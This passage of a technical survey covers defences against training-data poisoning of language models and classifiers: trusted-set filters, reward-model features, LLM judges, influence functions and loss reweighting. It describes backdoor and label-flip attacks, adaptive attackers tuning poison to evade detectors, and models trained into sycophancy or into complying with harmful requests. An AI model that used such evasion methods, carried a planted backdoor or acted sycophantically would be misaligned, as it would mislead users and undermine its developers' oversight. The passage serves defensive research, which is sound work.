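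On CIFAR-10, SAGE used those 22 images to defend against three attacks, each with 500 poisoned images meant to make the model misclassify one chosen picture without a trigger. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting, and the attacks then succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials. It discarded 1.5 to 2 percent of the training data, and between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. Against one of these attacks, a rival method with no verified examples discarded about 40 percent of the data and found fewer than 60 poisoned images.

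SAGE did less well against four backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from about 90 percent or more to between 13 and 46 percent. One competing defense reduced all four to around 10 percent or less, but it removed so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell to about half. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images. The attack's success rate still dropped from 30 to 10 percent, though that is only a change from six successes to two in 20 trials.

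When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random instead of balancing them across classes, the number of clean images wrongly removed rose from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. For text, topics would probably take the place of classes. A filter with two confirmed Tansley tea pairs might flag every honest question about tea unless the trusted set also contained clean pairs about tea.

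The researchers tested SAGE only on images, and not against an adaptive attacker. They note that an attacker could make the poisoned examples less alike, so that two confirmed ones would no longer resemble the rest, though this might weaken the attack. They also didn't test what happens if one of the "clean" references is poisoned.

### Training a model to separate poison from clean data

ASSET, an earlier method, needs no confirmed poison. Instead of relying on whatever differences a representation happens to show, Pan and colleagues trained a detector to create a difference. The detector alternates between two steps. It lowers a loss on a batch of trusted images, then raises the same loss on a batch from the corpus. In effect it minimizes

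(average loss on the trusted set) − (average loss on the corpus)

Suppose a share ε of the corpus is poisoned and the rest resembles the trusted set. If C is the average loss on clean images and P the average loss on poisoned ones, this is

C − [(1 − ε) · C + ε · P] = ε · (C − P)

The two pushes on clean images nearly cancel, and the remaining push raises the loss on poisoned images above the loss on clean ones. The loss can measure how unequal the detector's outputs for the different classes are, so the trusted images don't need labels.

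The basic method is weak when poison is rare, because the same formula multiplies the difference between C and P by ε and so gives it little influence. When 5 percent of the images carried a simple trigger, the basic detector caught only 39 percent of those images. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner loop that uses activations to pick the most suspicious images in each batch, and raised the loss only on those. Recall increased to 99.5 percent.

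To set the cutoff, ASSET ignores the half of the corpus with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the losses of the other half, and flags every example whose loss is extremely improbable under that curve. This assumes that no more than half the corpus is poisoned.

With 1,000 trusted images, ASSET caught an average of 95.8 percent of the poison from seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and never less than 90.7 percent, with an average false positive rate of 1.5 percent. The best earlier method averaged 83.5 percent but caught none of the 25 poisoned images in the hardest attack. ASSET also caught at least 95 percent of the poison on CIFAR-10 when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model. Reducing the trusted set to ten images barely changed its performance in the two attacks tested.

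The source of the trusted images mattered much more. For cleaning CIFAR-10, trusted images from the similar CIFAR-100 collection were nearly as good as images from CIFAR-10 itself. When the trusted images were pictures of traffic signs, the detector flagged every clean image and no poisoned ones. If a defender's staff write new trusted examples, the detector may similarly learn to separate the staff's style from everyone else's. Purity also mattered, and ten poisoned images among the 1,000 trusted ones were enough to make the detector useless.

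Pan and colleagues also attacked their own method. They gave the attacker the trusted set, the corpus and the detector's design, and added noise to each poisoned image until a trained detector assigned it a low loss. When they trained a new detector on the altered corpus, its recall fell to between 36 and 98 percent, depending on the attack. After filtering, one backdoor still worked 58 percent of the time. The others worked at most 23 percent of the time, partly because the noise had weakened several of them. When the attacker had to guess the detector's architecture, recall stayed above 83 percent and no backdoor worked more than 9 percent of the time.

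Using the flagged images to train the model against the attack brought every attack success rate below 4 percent, even when the attacker had full knowledge. In one case, however, the filter had also flagged 37 percent of the clean images, and this training cut the model's accuracy to 71 percent. The attacker in these tests optimized the noise against a single trained detector, so the results may be too favorable to the defense.

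The only evidence on text is one small test with movie reviews. Pan and colleagues added four nonsense words to 10 percent of the reviews, and ASSET caught all of the altered reviews with a false positive rate of 3.8 percent. Nonsense words are about the easiest kind of text poison to find.

### Why a reversed label is hard to see

Unlike a strange response, a flipped label leaves nothing in the text for a filter to measure, because the prompt and both responses are genuine and only the comparison is wrong. Kusaka and colleagues regard an annotator who can change only the label as arguably the most realistic attacker.

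A filter that represents a pair by its text alone cannot detect a flipped label. It calculates its numbers from only the prompt and the two responses, so flipping the label doesn't change those numbers or the pair's distance from any trusted example, and no cutoff can separate the flipped pair from the original.

A filter therefore has to represent the comparison itself. One way is to subtract the rejected response's features from the preferred response's, which gives a difference vector d. Reversing the label turns d into −d. If trusted pairs on similar prompts consistently point one way, as they might when one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, a flipped pair will point the opposite way and be easier to detect. This helps much less when the two responses barely differ, because d is then short and lies close to −d. RankPoison chose pairs of this kind.

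There is also a limit that no representation can overcome. Pan and colleagues argued that a perfect detector of backdoor images must exist because images with the trigger never occur in clean data. They relied on a standard result that the lowest possible error rate for telling two equally common kinds of data apart is

½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds never overlap and 0 if they are identical. But a flipped pair can occur in clean data, because honest annotators make the same mistakes. If TV were 0.6, the best possible detector would still be wrong 20 percent of the time.

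The defender can easily make known bad examples of label flips by reversing the labels on trusted pairs, and a method like SAGE could use these as its confirmed poison. However, they represent random flips, and an attacker is likely to choose which pairs to flip more carefully.

### Safety features inside a reward model

Reward models are built to compare responses, so they are a natural place to look for features that describe a comparison. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs labeled for safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection, in this case 64 at a time out of 16,384. Features of this kind often correspond to something a person can name, such as insults or a refusal to give illegal advice.

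To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues added up how strongly each feature i was active in all the preferred responses (hᵢ⁺) and in all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and calculated

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrasts, and the researchers kept 32 that it rated as strongly related to safety. For each response, they added the activity of the features with positive contrasts, subtracted the activity of those with negative contrasts, and divided by the response's length. A pair's score is the result for the preferred response minus the result for the rejected one.

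Suppose a refusal scores 0.3 per token and a harmful answer scores −1.1. If the label favors the refusal, the pair scores 0.3 − (−1.1) = 1.4, and if someone reverses the label, it scores −1.4. A filter needs this change of sign to detect a flip. Shi and colleagues cleaned the dataset by removing the pairs with the lowest scores.

Removing 4 percent of the pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2 percent and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5 percent. Removing the same number at random changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing up to 10 percent brought no further gain. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs instead, the smaller model's accuracy never rose above 92.8 percent.

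The gains are modest, and some of the paper's examples show why. One low-scoring pair concerns how to use someone's personal information without getting caught. The preferred response begins to explain and the rejected one advises against it, so the label looks wrong. In another pair, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred response gives sensible writing advice, while the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. The label is right, but the pair still has a negative score because a refusal activates the features for safe behavior. Removing such pairs may teach the model to refuse too often.

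Shi and colleagues also used the score to attack the model. When they reversed the labels on the 0.5 percent of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 83.1 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed about the same. Random flips did no harm. Reversing a label changes the sign of the score, so the flipped pairs should be among the lowest-scoring in the dataset and easy for the same method to find. But the researchers didn't test whether SAFER finds planted poison, and a reward model trained on poisoned labels may have learned different features.

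SAFER doesn't use a trusted set, but it could. The contrasts sᵢ depend on the labels in the corpus. If a share ε of the labels is reversed at random, the difference hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ shrinks to about 1 − 2ε of its original value, so reversing 5 percent of the labels would leave about 90 percent of it. An attacker who picks the most informative pairs could do more damage. Calculating the contrasts from trusted pairs would avoid the problem, though a small set would give noisier estimates. The defender would still need to know what to look for, because features chosen for safety are unlikely to reveal a preference for Tansley tea.

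### Language models as judges

A defender can have a language model read each example and decide whether it belongs, instead of comparing numbers. The prompt might include several trusted examples, perhaps a few confirmed bad ones, and the example to judge. The model should catch a full answer to a dangerous request, a label that favors an obviously harmful response, or an odd word at the end of a prompt, because each is visible in a single example.

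A judge is bad at detecting poison when each poisoned example looks reasonable. Furukawa and Oprea had a judge check their demonstrations for relevance, safety, privacy and other qualities, without trusted examples to compare them with. It caught 4.1 percent of the poison, and 1.7 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Flagging at random would have been slightly more precise, since 1.9 percent of the data was poisoned.

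One remedy is to have the judge look for patterns first. Draganov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-mini up to 1,000 random examples at once and asked it to identify suspicious themes. The model then checked each example against those themes. This method could expose a brand that comes up too often, but it failed against their own attack, Phantom Transfer. Confirmed examples might help by showing the judge what to look for. In the experiment with angry requests described earlier, GPT-5.2 found more of the poison when told which emotion was the trigger.

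For preference pairs, judges have had mixed results even with ordinary errors. *Clean First, Align Later* had GPT-4o score both responses in each pair and flagged the pair if the rejected response scored higher. It compared this with a majority vote of six publicly available reward models. After training Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version of the data, the researchers had a separate reward model score its answers. Higher is better:

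| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, pairs removed | Majority vote, pairs removed | Majority vote, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Voting beat the single judge on all four datasets. A reward model did the scoring, which might favor voting by reward models, but voting also won on three of the four datasets in GPT-4o's comparisons. The two methods disagreed mostly on pairs of similar quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o had to pick one and agreed with the label about half the time, so about half of these pairs stayed in. The reward models tended to split their votes on these pairs, which made removal more likely.

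Removing suspicious pairs worked better than reversing their labels. Many of the flagged pairs had vague or empty prompts, which no label could fix, and some were already labeled correctly. The benchmark contains no planted poison, and it can't measure recall because nobody knows the correct label for every pair in these datasets.

Cost is the other limitation. *ToxScreen* (2026), a method for checking whether a model has been poisoned, needed ratings for about 24,000 candidates. The paper describes separate calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 as prohibitively expensive and uses a small open model instead. Trusted examples add to the cost because the judge has to read them again with each candidate. If each example has 400 tokens, a prompt with ten trusted examples and one candidate has 4,400. Judging a million candidates then takes 4.4 billion tokens, which would cost $4,400 at an assumed price of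 one dollar per million tokens, compared with $400 without the trusted examples.

That may be affordable for a large developer, but the cost grows with every extra judge and every repeat. It is cheaper to run an embedding filter over the whole corpus and then run the judge only on the examples the filter flags. The judge can restore clean examples that were flagged by mistake, but it can't catch poisoned examples that the filter missed.

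## Tracing poisoned examples by their influence on trusted ones

A filter removes examples that look unusual, whether or not they do any harm. A defender with enough compute for a trial run can instead estimate the harm, by training a model on the whole corpus and calculating how much each example raised or lowered the model's loss on the trusted set. Measuring this directly requires deleting each example in turn, retraining and comparing the losses, which takes 100,000 training runs for 100,000 examples. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate every example's effect from a single run.

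### The effect of giving one example more weight

Let θ be the model's parameters, a list of d numbers, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over all n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

Now give example i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes L(θ) + ε · ℓᵢ(θ) instead. Call the new best parameters θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

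∇L(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, a small change to the loss moves the parameters a long way, and multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for that.

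Let T(θ) be the average loss on the trusted set. By the chain rule, T changes at the rate

score(i) = −∇T(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*)

This is the influence score. It is positive when extra weight on example i raises the trusted loss, which makes the example a suspect, and negative when extra weight lowers that loss. Removing the example amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so it should change the trusted loss by about −score(i)/n.

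For preference data, ℓᵢ is the Bradley-Terry loss. Let m be the reward model's margin, its score for response A minus its score for response B. If the label favors A, the gradient is

∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(m)) · ∇m

If someone reverses the label, it becomes

∇ℓ = σ(m) · ∇m

The reversed pair pushes the model in the opposite direction, so its influence score has the opposite sign. The two scores are equal in magnitude only if the model favors neither response. If it already prefers A, the reversed pair's score is larger in magnitude. Flipping a label therefore changes the influence score a great deal, even though no filter that checks only the text can detect the flip.

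The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Neither is true of a language model, so defenders use the scores to rank examples and don't rely on the predicted size of the change.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so the score is minus the dot product of two gradients. The first parameter governs ordinary answers, and the second governs answers to prompts with a trigger. The trusted set has only ordinary prompts, and its gradient is (1, 0). A clean training pair has the gradient (0.8, 0.1). The model is undecided about this pair, so its flipped copy has the gradient (−0.8, −0.1). A backdoor example has the gradient (0, 1).

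| Training example | Gradient | Score with trusted gradient (1, 0) | Score with trusted gradient (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | (0.8, 0.1) | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Flipped copy | (−0.8, −0.1) | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Backdoor example | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

With ordinary trusted prompts, the clean pair scores −0.8 and its flipped copy scores +0.8, so the flip is easy to find. The backdoor example scores 0 and goes unnoticed, because it changes the model only where the trusted examples don't test it. In a real network, the two kinds of answers share parameters, so the score would rarely be exactly zero, but it could easily be too small to stand out.

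In the last column, the defender has written one trusted example that pairs the trigger with safe behavior. Its gradient is (0, −1), the opposite of the backdoor example's, so the backdoor example now scores +1. To write the trusted example, the defender has to guess the trigger, perhaps from the word counts described earlier.

Even a correct guess at the trigger can have little effect on the average trusted gradient. If 1,199 trusted examples are ordinary and one contains the trigger, the average is about (0.999, −0.0008). The backdoor example then scores 0.0008, while a flipped pair scores 0.8, about a thousand times as much. Calculating separate scores for each trusted example, or for small groups of them, is safer, but it also gives clean examples more chances to score high by accident.

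### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Computing H⁻¹ is the obstacle. Min and colleagues trained reward models by adding 42 million weights to an 8-billion-parameter model and training only those. The Hessian for the added weights would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up about 7 petabytes, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights.

They used an existing approximation called DataInf. It replaces the Hessian with the average of n simple matrices of the form λI + vⱼvⱼᵀ, where vⱼ is the gradient of training example j, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. It then inverts each simple matrix separately, for which there is an exact formula, and averages the results:

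H⁻¹ ≈ (1/(nλ)) Σⱼ [I − vⱼvⱼᵀ / (λ + vⱼᵀvⱼ)]

Putting this into the influence score leaves nothing but dot products between gradients:

score(i) ≈ −(1/λ) · [∇T·vᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (∇T·vⱼ)(vⱼ·vᵢ) / (λ + vⱼ·vⱼ)]

The first term measures how closely example i's gradient matches the trusted gradient. The sum discounts directions that many training examples share. The method approximates the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. The worst-case error grows with the square of a layer's size, so the approximation may be less accurate for larger models.

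Storing the gradients is also difficult, because each takes 160 megabytes and 100,000 pairs would need 16 terabytes. Min and colleagues shuffle the entries of each gradient, multiply them by random numbers and add them up within about 65,000 equal-sized bins. This shrinks a gradient to 256 kilobytes and roughly preserves dot products, because the errors from unrelated entries tend to cancel. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and calculating all the scores then took 92.3 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours, because it had to compute the gradients twice. With the compressed gradients stored, a defender can also test new trusted examples with little computation.

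Another approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and represents its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. It is still slow. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) reported in *IF-Guide* that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on one H100 processor. They cut this to 7.5 hours by using a 160-million-parameter model and faster arithmetic, and found that the smaller model's scores were still useful for training the larger one.

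The method that needs the least compute drops the Hessian and compares only the directions of the gradients. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found this almost as good as EK-FAC for choosing which data to remove. They also found that, across the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families, scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but each model's own scores worked best. As described earlier, the most influential poisoned pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other models. Scores from a small model may therefore work well for a larger model in the same family but poorly for an unrelated one.

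### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested influence scores on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, using reward models based on Llama-3-8B. They reversed some labels to imitate two common habits of labelers. In one version they changed 6.56 percent of the labels (about 980) to favor the longer response. In the other they changed 4.17 percent (about 625) to favor the more sycophantic response, as rated by language models.

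Influence scores had an AUROC of 0.80 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy, while detectors based on distance from the trusted pairs or on the reward model's uncertainty had about 0.6. Influence scores also found more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did at the same false positive rate.

Even so, 0.80 is far too low to achieve the recall that the earlier calculations require. If the scores of clean and reversed pairs followed two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the clean pairs would catch only about 13 percent of the reversed ones. Catching 80 percent would require flagging more than a third of the clean pairs. These scores are better for deciding what people should read first than for deleting data automatically.

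They work well for that purpose. The 47 mislabeled pairs mentioned earlier came from the top 100 in a ranking of the original, unaltered labels. Of the other 53, 38 were correctly labeled and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100, annotators judged only 13 to be mislabeled.

Influence scores needed only 50 trusted examples, whereas the language-model judges didn't improve when given up to 50. The AUROC was only 0.620 when the trusted pairs came from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset. A general validation set also did worse than one the researchers selected to expose the bias.

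These were simulated biases, not attacks. The researchers reversed labels according to a simple rule and didn't choose pairs to do the most damage or avoid detection. None of the pairs contained a trigger, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. However, the length experiment resembles RankPoison, which also made longer responses win, so a trusted set of concise answers might help expose that attack.

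### Scores that change from one run to the next

Influence scores can change with random details of training, such as the order of the examples. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment with handwritten digits that swapped the order of two training images and changed nothing else. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. A defender who deletes the top-ranked examples from one run may therefore be deleting examples that hardly matter in the next.

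Panda and colleagues propose a definition of influence that takes this into account. Imagine training many times with an example and many times without it, and recording the loss on a test question after each run. The example is influential if an observer can tell from the recorded losses whether it was present. Let α be the rate at which the observer wrongly concludes that the example was missing, and β the rate at which the observer wrongly concludes that it was present. The influence is

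μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If α is 5 percent and β is 20 percent, μ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. An observer who can only guess, with an α of 5 percent and a β of 95 percent, gets a μ of zero.

The f-INE method avoids retraining the model hundreds of times by collecting its measurements at many points during one training run. At each point, it compares the test question's gradient with the gradients of one batch that includes the example and another that doesn't. It also trains a second model alongside the first to reduce noise.

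To test f-INE on poisoned data, researchers added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The model then gave more negative answers about both subjects. Averaged over three runs, the top 20 percent of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 percent of the Biden instructions, compared with 44 percent for LESS, an established method that averages gradient similarities over training. f-INE's scores also varied less between runs than those from LESS.

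One poisoned example, a story about Biden's childhood with a faintly cynical ending, shows why f-INE improves on LESS. Its average gradient similarity was close to that of ordinary data, so LESS missed it. But the similarity was unusually high at some points in training, and f-INE ranked the example in the top 10 percent.

Still, a defender who removed the top 20 percent would discard mostly clean data and could miss almost 20 of the 50 instructions. The researchers also calculated influence on ten test questions about the subject under attack. A defender with a general trusted set would not have those questions.

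### Poison that the model has learned too well

A poisoned example can also drop out of the ranking because the attack has succeeded. Once a model has fully learned an example, its loss on that example is close to zero and the gradient is very small, so the influence score shrinks.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, called this the low-loss penalty. They demonstrated it on a deliberately easy case, a classifier trained on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. The model always classified new zeros as airplanes, but it sorted them almost at random when the 150 zeros were left out of training, so those zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of four standard influence methods consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

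Their remedy, renormalization, scales every gradient to length 1 so that only its direction counts. Suppose the gradient of the suspicious prediction is (1, 0), a learned poisoned example has the gradient (0.01, 0), and a difficult clean example has (0.5, 2). The dot products are 0.01 and 0.5, so the clean example appears 50 times as influential. After renormalization the values are 1 and 0.24, and the poisoned example comes first. The full method, called GAS, adds up these values over checkpoints saved during training:

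GAS(i) = Σₜ (ηₜ / b) · cos(∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), ∇ℓ_test(θₜ))

Here θₜ is the model at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the learning rate at that point, b is the batch size, and ℓ_test is the loss on the suspicious prediction. Using several checkpoints helps because the poison may have had a high loss before the model learned it.

GAS doesn't need a trusted set. It starts from an input on which the attack works and looks for the training examples that led to the model's answer. To find such inputs, Hammoudeh and Lowd examine many inputs and select those for which a few training examples have exceptionally high influence. For an ordinary input, the influence is usually spread over many examples. A defender of a language model would need to examine at least one prompt containing the trigger, perhaps from logs of real use.

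In a test with 50 poisoned sentences among about 67,000 movie-review sentences, the method removed 99.6 percent of the poison and only 0.02 percent of the clean data. Against a clean-label attack on images, it removed 65.1 percent of the poison. The attack on the examined input always failed afterwards by design, because the procedure keeps removing examples and retraining until the model stops making the mistake. A test on a speech-recognition backdoor provides better evidence because it measured the attack on more than the examined input. Cleaning the data using a single triggered recording reduced the attack's success rate across all triggered recordings from 100 to 4.7 percent.

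Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried to evade detection by adjusting the clean-label attack's poisoned images to have low GAS scores while still working. The method's detection score, on which 1 is perfect and random ranking would get about 0.002, fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. However, memory limits restricted the attack to 40 poisoned images and four checkpoints, so an attacker with more computing power might do better. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to work less well if an attack needs very few poisoned examples, if poison makes up as much as a tenth of the data and so no longer stands out, or if the attacker makes poison that is no more influential than clean data. All of their tests used classifiers, the largest with 125 million parameters.

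### Influence as a first screen

Influence scores alone flag a lot of clean data, so a defender might use them to narrow the list of suspect examples and then check what those examples contain. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) did this for summarization models in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. Their attacks used no trigger, and the poisoned summaries reversed the document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a demographic stereotype.

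They trained a model on the poisoned data and calculated DataInf scores for the training examples against 1,000 clean documents. They selected the 20 percent of examples with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, and used separate tools to check them for mismatched sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and bias. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the selected examples included 71 to 86 percent of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the attack.

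The reported recall after the content checks is higher, at 84 to 94 percent. The checks cover only the top 20 percent of examples, so they can't raise the share of all the poison that is caught. The higher figures presumably count only the poison that reached the checks, in which case overall recall was roughly 60 to 80 percent.

Thota and Nilizadeh tested an adaptive attack that spreads the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent, and precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) fell from 89.2 to 84.6 percent. If recall again counts only the examples that reached the checks, the real drop was larger. The attack also undermines their suggestion that a defender without clean data could treat the least influential examples as a trusted set, because some of those examples would be poisoned.

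The checks were also designed specifically for the four attacks, and a summary that included a recommendation for Tansley tea would probably pass all of them. After detection, the researchers continued training the poisoned model to raise its loss on the flagged examples, which removed 85.3 percent of the bad behavior in 14 minutes on average. Retraining without the flagged examples removed all of it in 18 minutes, so their method saved only about four minutes in these experiments.

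### From an unwanted behavior to the pairs that taught it

Tracing a behavior with activations takes less compute than tracing it with gradients. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used activations to trace a fault that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterward it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

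The researchers collected 150 requests of this kind. For each one, they ran the model's earlier version over both its own refusal and the later version's harmful answer, and averaged the activations over each response. Subtracting the refusal's average from the harmful answer's gave a vector for the change in behavior, and they averaged these vectors into one, b. For each training pair i, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the preferred response's to get dᵢ, and ranked the pairs by

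score(i) = cos(b, dᵢ)

A high score means the label rewards the same change that the model went through. As with an influence function, reversing a label changes the sign of the score. *Concept Influence* (2026) explains this resemblance by showing that simple methods of this kind are first-order approximations of an influence function aimed at a concept inside the model. It also shows that they perform comparably while running more than ten times as fast.

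When the researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO, the harmful behavior fell by 63 percent, and the model did no worse on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. In many of the top pairs, the response labeled as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused. Reversing those labels instead of removing the pairs reduced the behavior by 78 percent but slightly lowered mathematics scores.

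Ranking the whole dataset with the activation method cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge. The alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but the activation method achieved the largest reduction overall.

A trusted set could supply behavior vectors, which are half of what this method needs. Each vector comes from the difference between the trained model's response to a trusted prompt and the verified response. If the model answers every trusted prompt well, the set reveals no bad behavior to trace.

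### When no small group of examples is responsible

The same method failed on another unwanted behavior, sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO. They built a behavior vector as Goodfire had done and removed up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 pairs, but the model remained as sycophantic as before.

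Failing to find the responsible pairs doesn't prove that there are none, since the ranking might have been bad. But Blank and colleagues also trained on random samples of the data and found that about 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. By the formula for recall given earlier, a defender would have to remove more than 1 − 75,000/260,000, or 71 percent, of the corpus before the behavior began to weaken.

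No individual pair looks sycophantic either. Only 11 conversations in the dataset have a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give in to a false objection in any of them. A judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9 percent of preferred responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. The signal apparently comes from the models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. When the researchers reversed all of these labels, the rate at which the trained model gave in fell from 35 percent to 0.6 percent.

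Tracing works if the harm is concentrated in few enough examples that removing them leaves too little to teach the behavior. An accurate ranking isn't enough, as Paulo and colleagues showed with 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Fine-tuning on this advice made a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, to about 45 percent of test questions. Removing the 20 percent of examples with the highest influence lowered that to 40 percent, while removing the 20 percent with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55 percent. The ranking was therefore meaningful but of little use as a defense, because all the examples were harmful and even a random 5 percent of them produced about the full effect.

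Harm sometimes seems to be spread across more of the data than it is because the influence scores are too coarse. Coalson and colleagues scored web documents by their influence on toxic language, removed the top tenth and retrained. Toxicity fell by at most 10 percent. Removing half of the documents lowered it by only 33 percent and made the model noticeably less fluent. The highest-scoring documents often contained common words that support any kind of text, toxic or not. The researchers improved the scores by subtracting each document's influence on harmless text and by scoring individual tokens, which let them single out a toxic sentence in an otherwise normal document. They then penalized the model for predicting the selected tokens, about 2 percent of the total, which reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten.

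These results suggest that two kinds of poisoning are hard to handle by tracing influence. A backdoor planted with 250 examples involves few enough examples to remove, but they may have almost no influence on trusted prompts that lack the trigger. A general shift in the model's opinions affects its responses to ordinary trusted prompts, but an attacker can spread the poisoning thinly over thousands of examples, as Phantom Transfer does.

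In that second case it can help to score sources instead of examples. Goodfire's largest reduction, 84 percent, came from dropping all the data written by the four worst of the 20 models that had contributed to the dataset. Averaging the scores from each source can reveal a shift too small to detect in any single example. Suppose influence scores have a standard deviation of about 1 across examples, and one source's poison shifts its average score by only 0.05. The average over 10,000 examples from that source has a standard error of 0.01, so the shift would stand out by five standard errors. The defender needs a record of where each example came from, and should compare sources on similar prompts, because a difference in topic or style could easily produce a shift of the same size.

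## Correcting or reweighting the training loss

Filtering and tracing both produce a list of examples to delete. Deletion is wasteful when many labels are doubtful, because most doubtful labels are still right. A defender can instead keep every example and change the training loss, using the trusted set to estimate how reliable each label is. Researchers developed these methods for accidental labeling errors, which they handle well, but they can do worse than ordinary training against a deliberate attack.

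### From one error rate to learned weights

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks et al., 2018) introduced Gold Loss Correction. The method first trains a classifier on the untrusted labels, including the wrong ones, and then runs it on trusted examples whose true labels are known. Suppose users have marked a chatbot's answers as good or bad. If the classifier gives "bad" an average probability of 0.1 on trusted answers that are really good, the method's estimate is that about 10 percent of good answers in the corpus are mislabeled. Similarly, an average probability of 0.2 for "good" on trusted bad answers would give an estimate of about 20 percent of bad answers marked as good.

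A second classifier then learns to predict the true label. The method adjusts its prediction for the expected labeling errors before comparing it with an untrusted label. Suppose the corpus labels 90% of good answers and 20% of bad answers as good. If the classifier gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being good, the probability that its untrusted label is "good" should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Training compares the untrusted label with 0.83, so the classifier doesn't have to distort its prediction to fit the errors. For trusted examples, the method uses the ordinary loss.

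These rates apply to the whole corpus. If an attacker reverses 0.5 percent of the labels, all on prompts with a trigger, the estimated rates barely change, and the method treats the labels on triggered prompts as being as reliable as any others.

Shu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, learn weights instead of error rates. (This is the MW-Net that lost accuracy when Zeng and colleagues contaminated its trusted set.) Earlier methods needed someone to choose a weighting rule by hand, as *CMW-Net* (2022), a later extension, points out. Meta-Weight-Net uses a small network V, with parameters φ, that takes an example's training loss and returns a weight. It solves two linked problems:

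choose φ to minimize the average loss of θ(φ) on the trusted set

where θ(φ) minimizes Σ V(ℓᵢ; φ) · ℓᵢ

The lower line trains the model on the weighted corpus, and the upper line adjusts the weighting rule until that model does well on the trusted examples. The trusted set should have correct labels and a balanced mix of classes.

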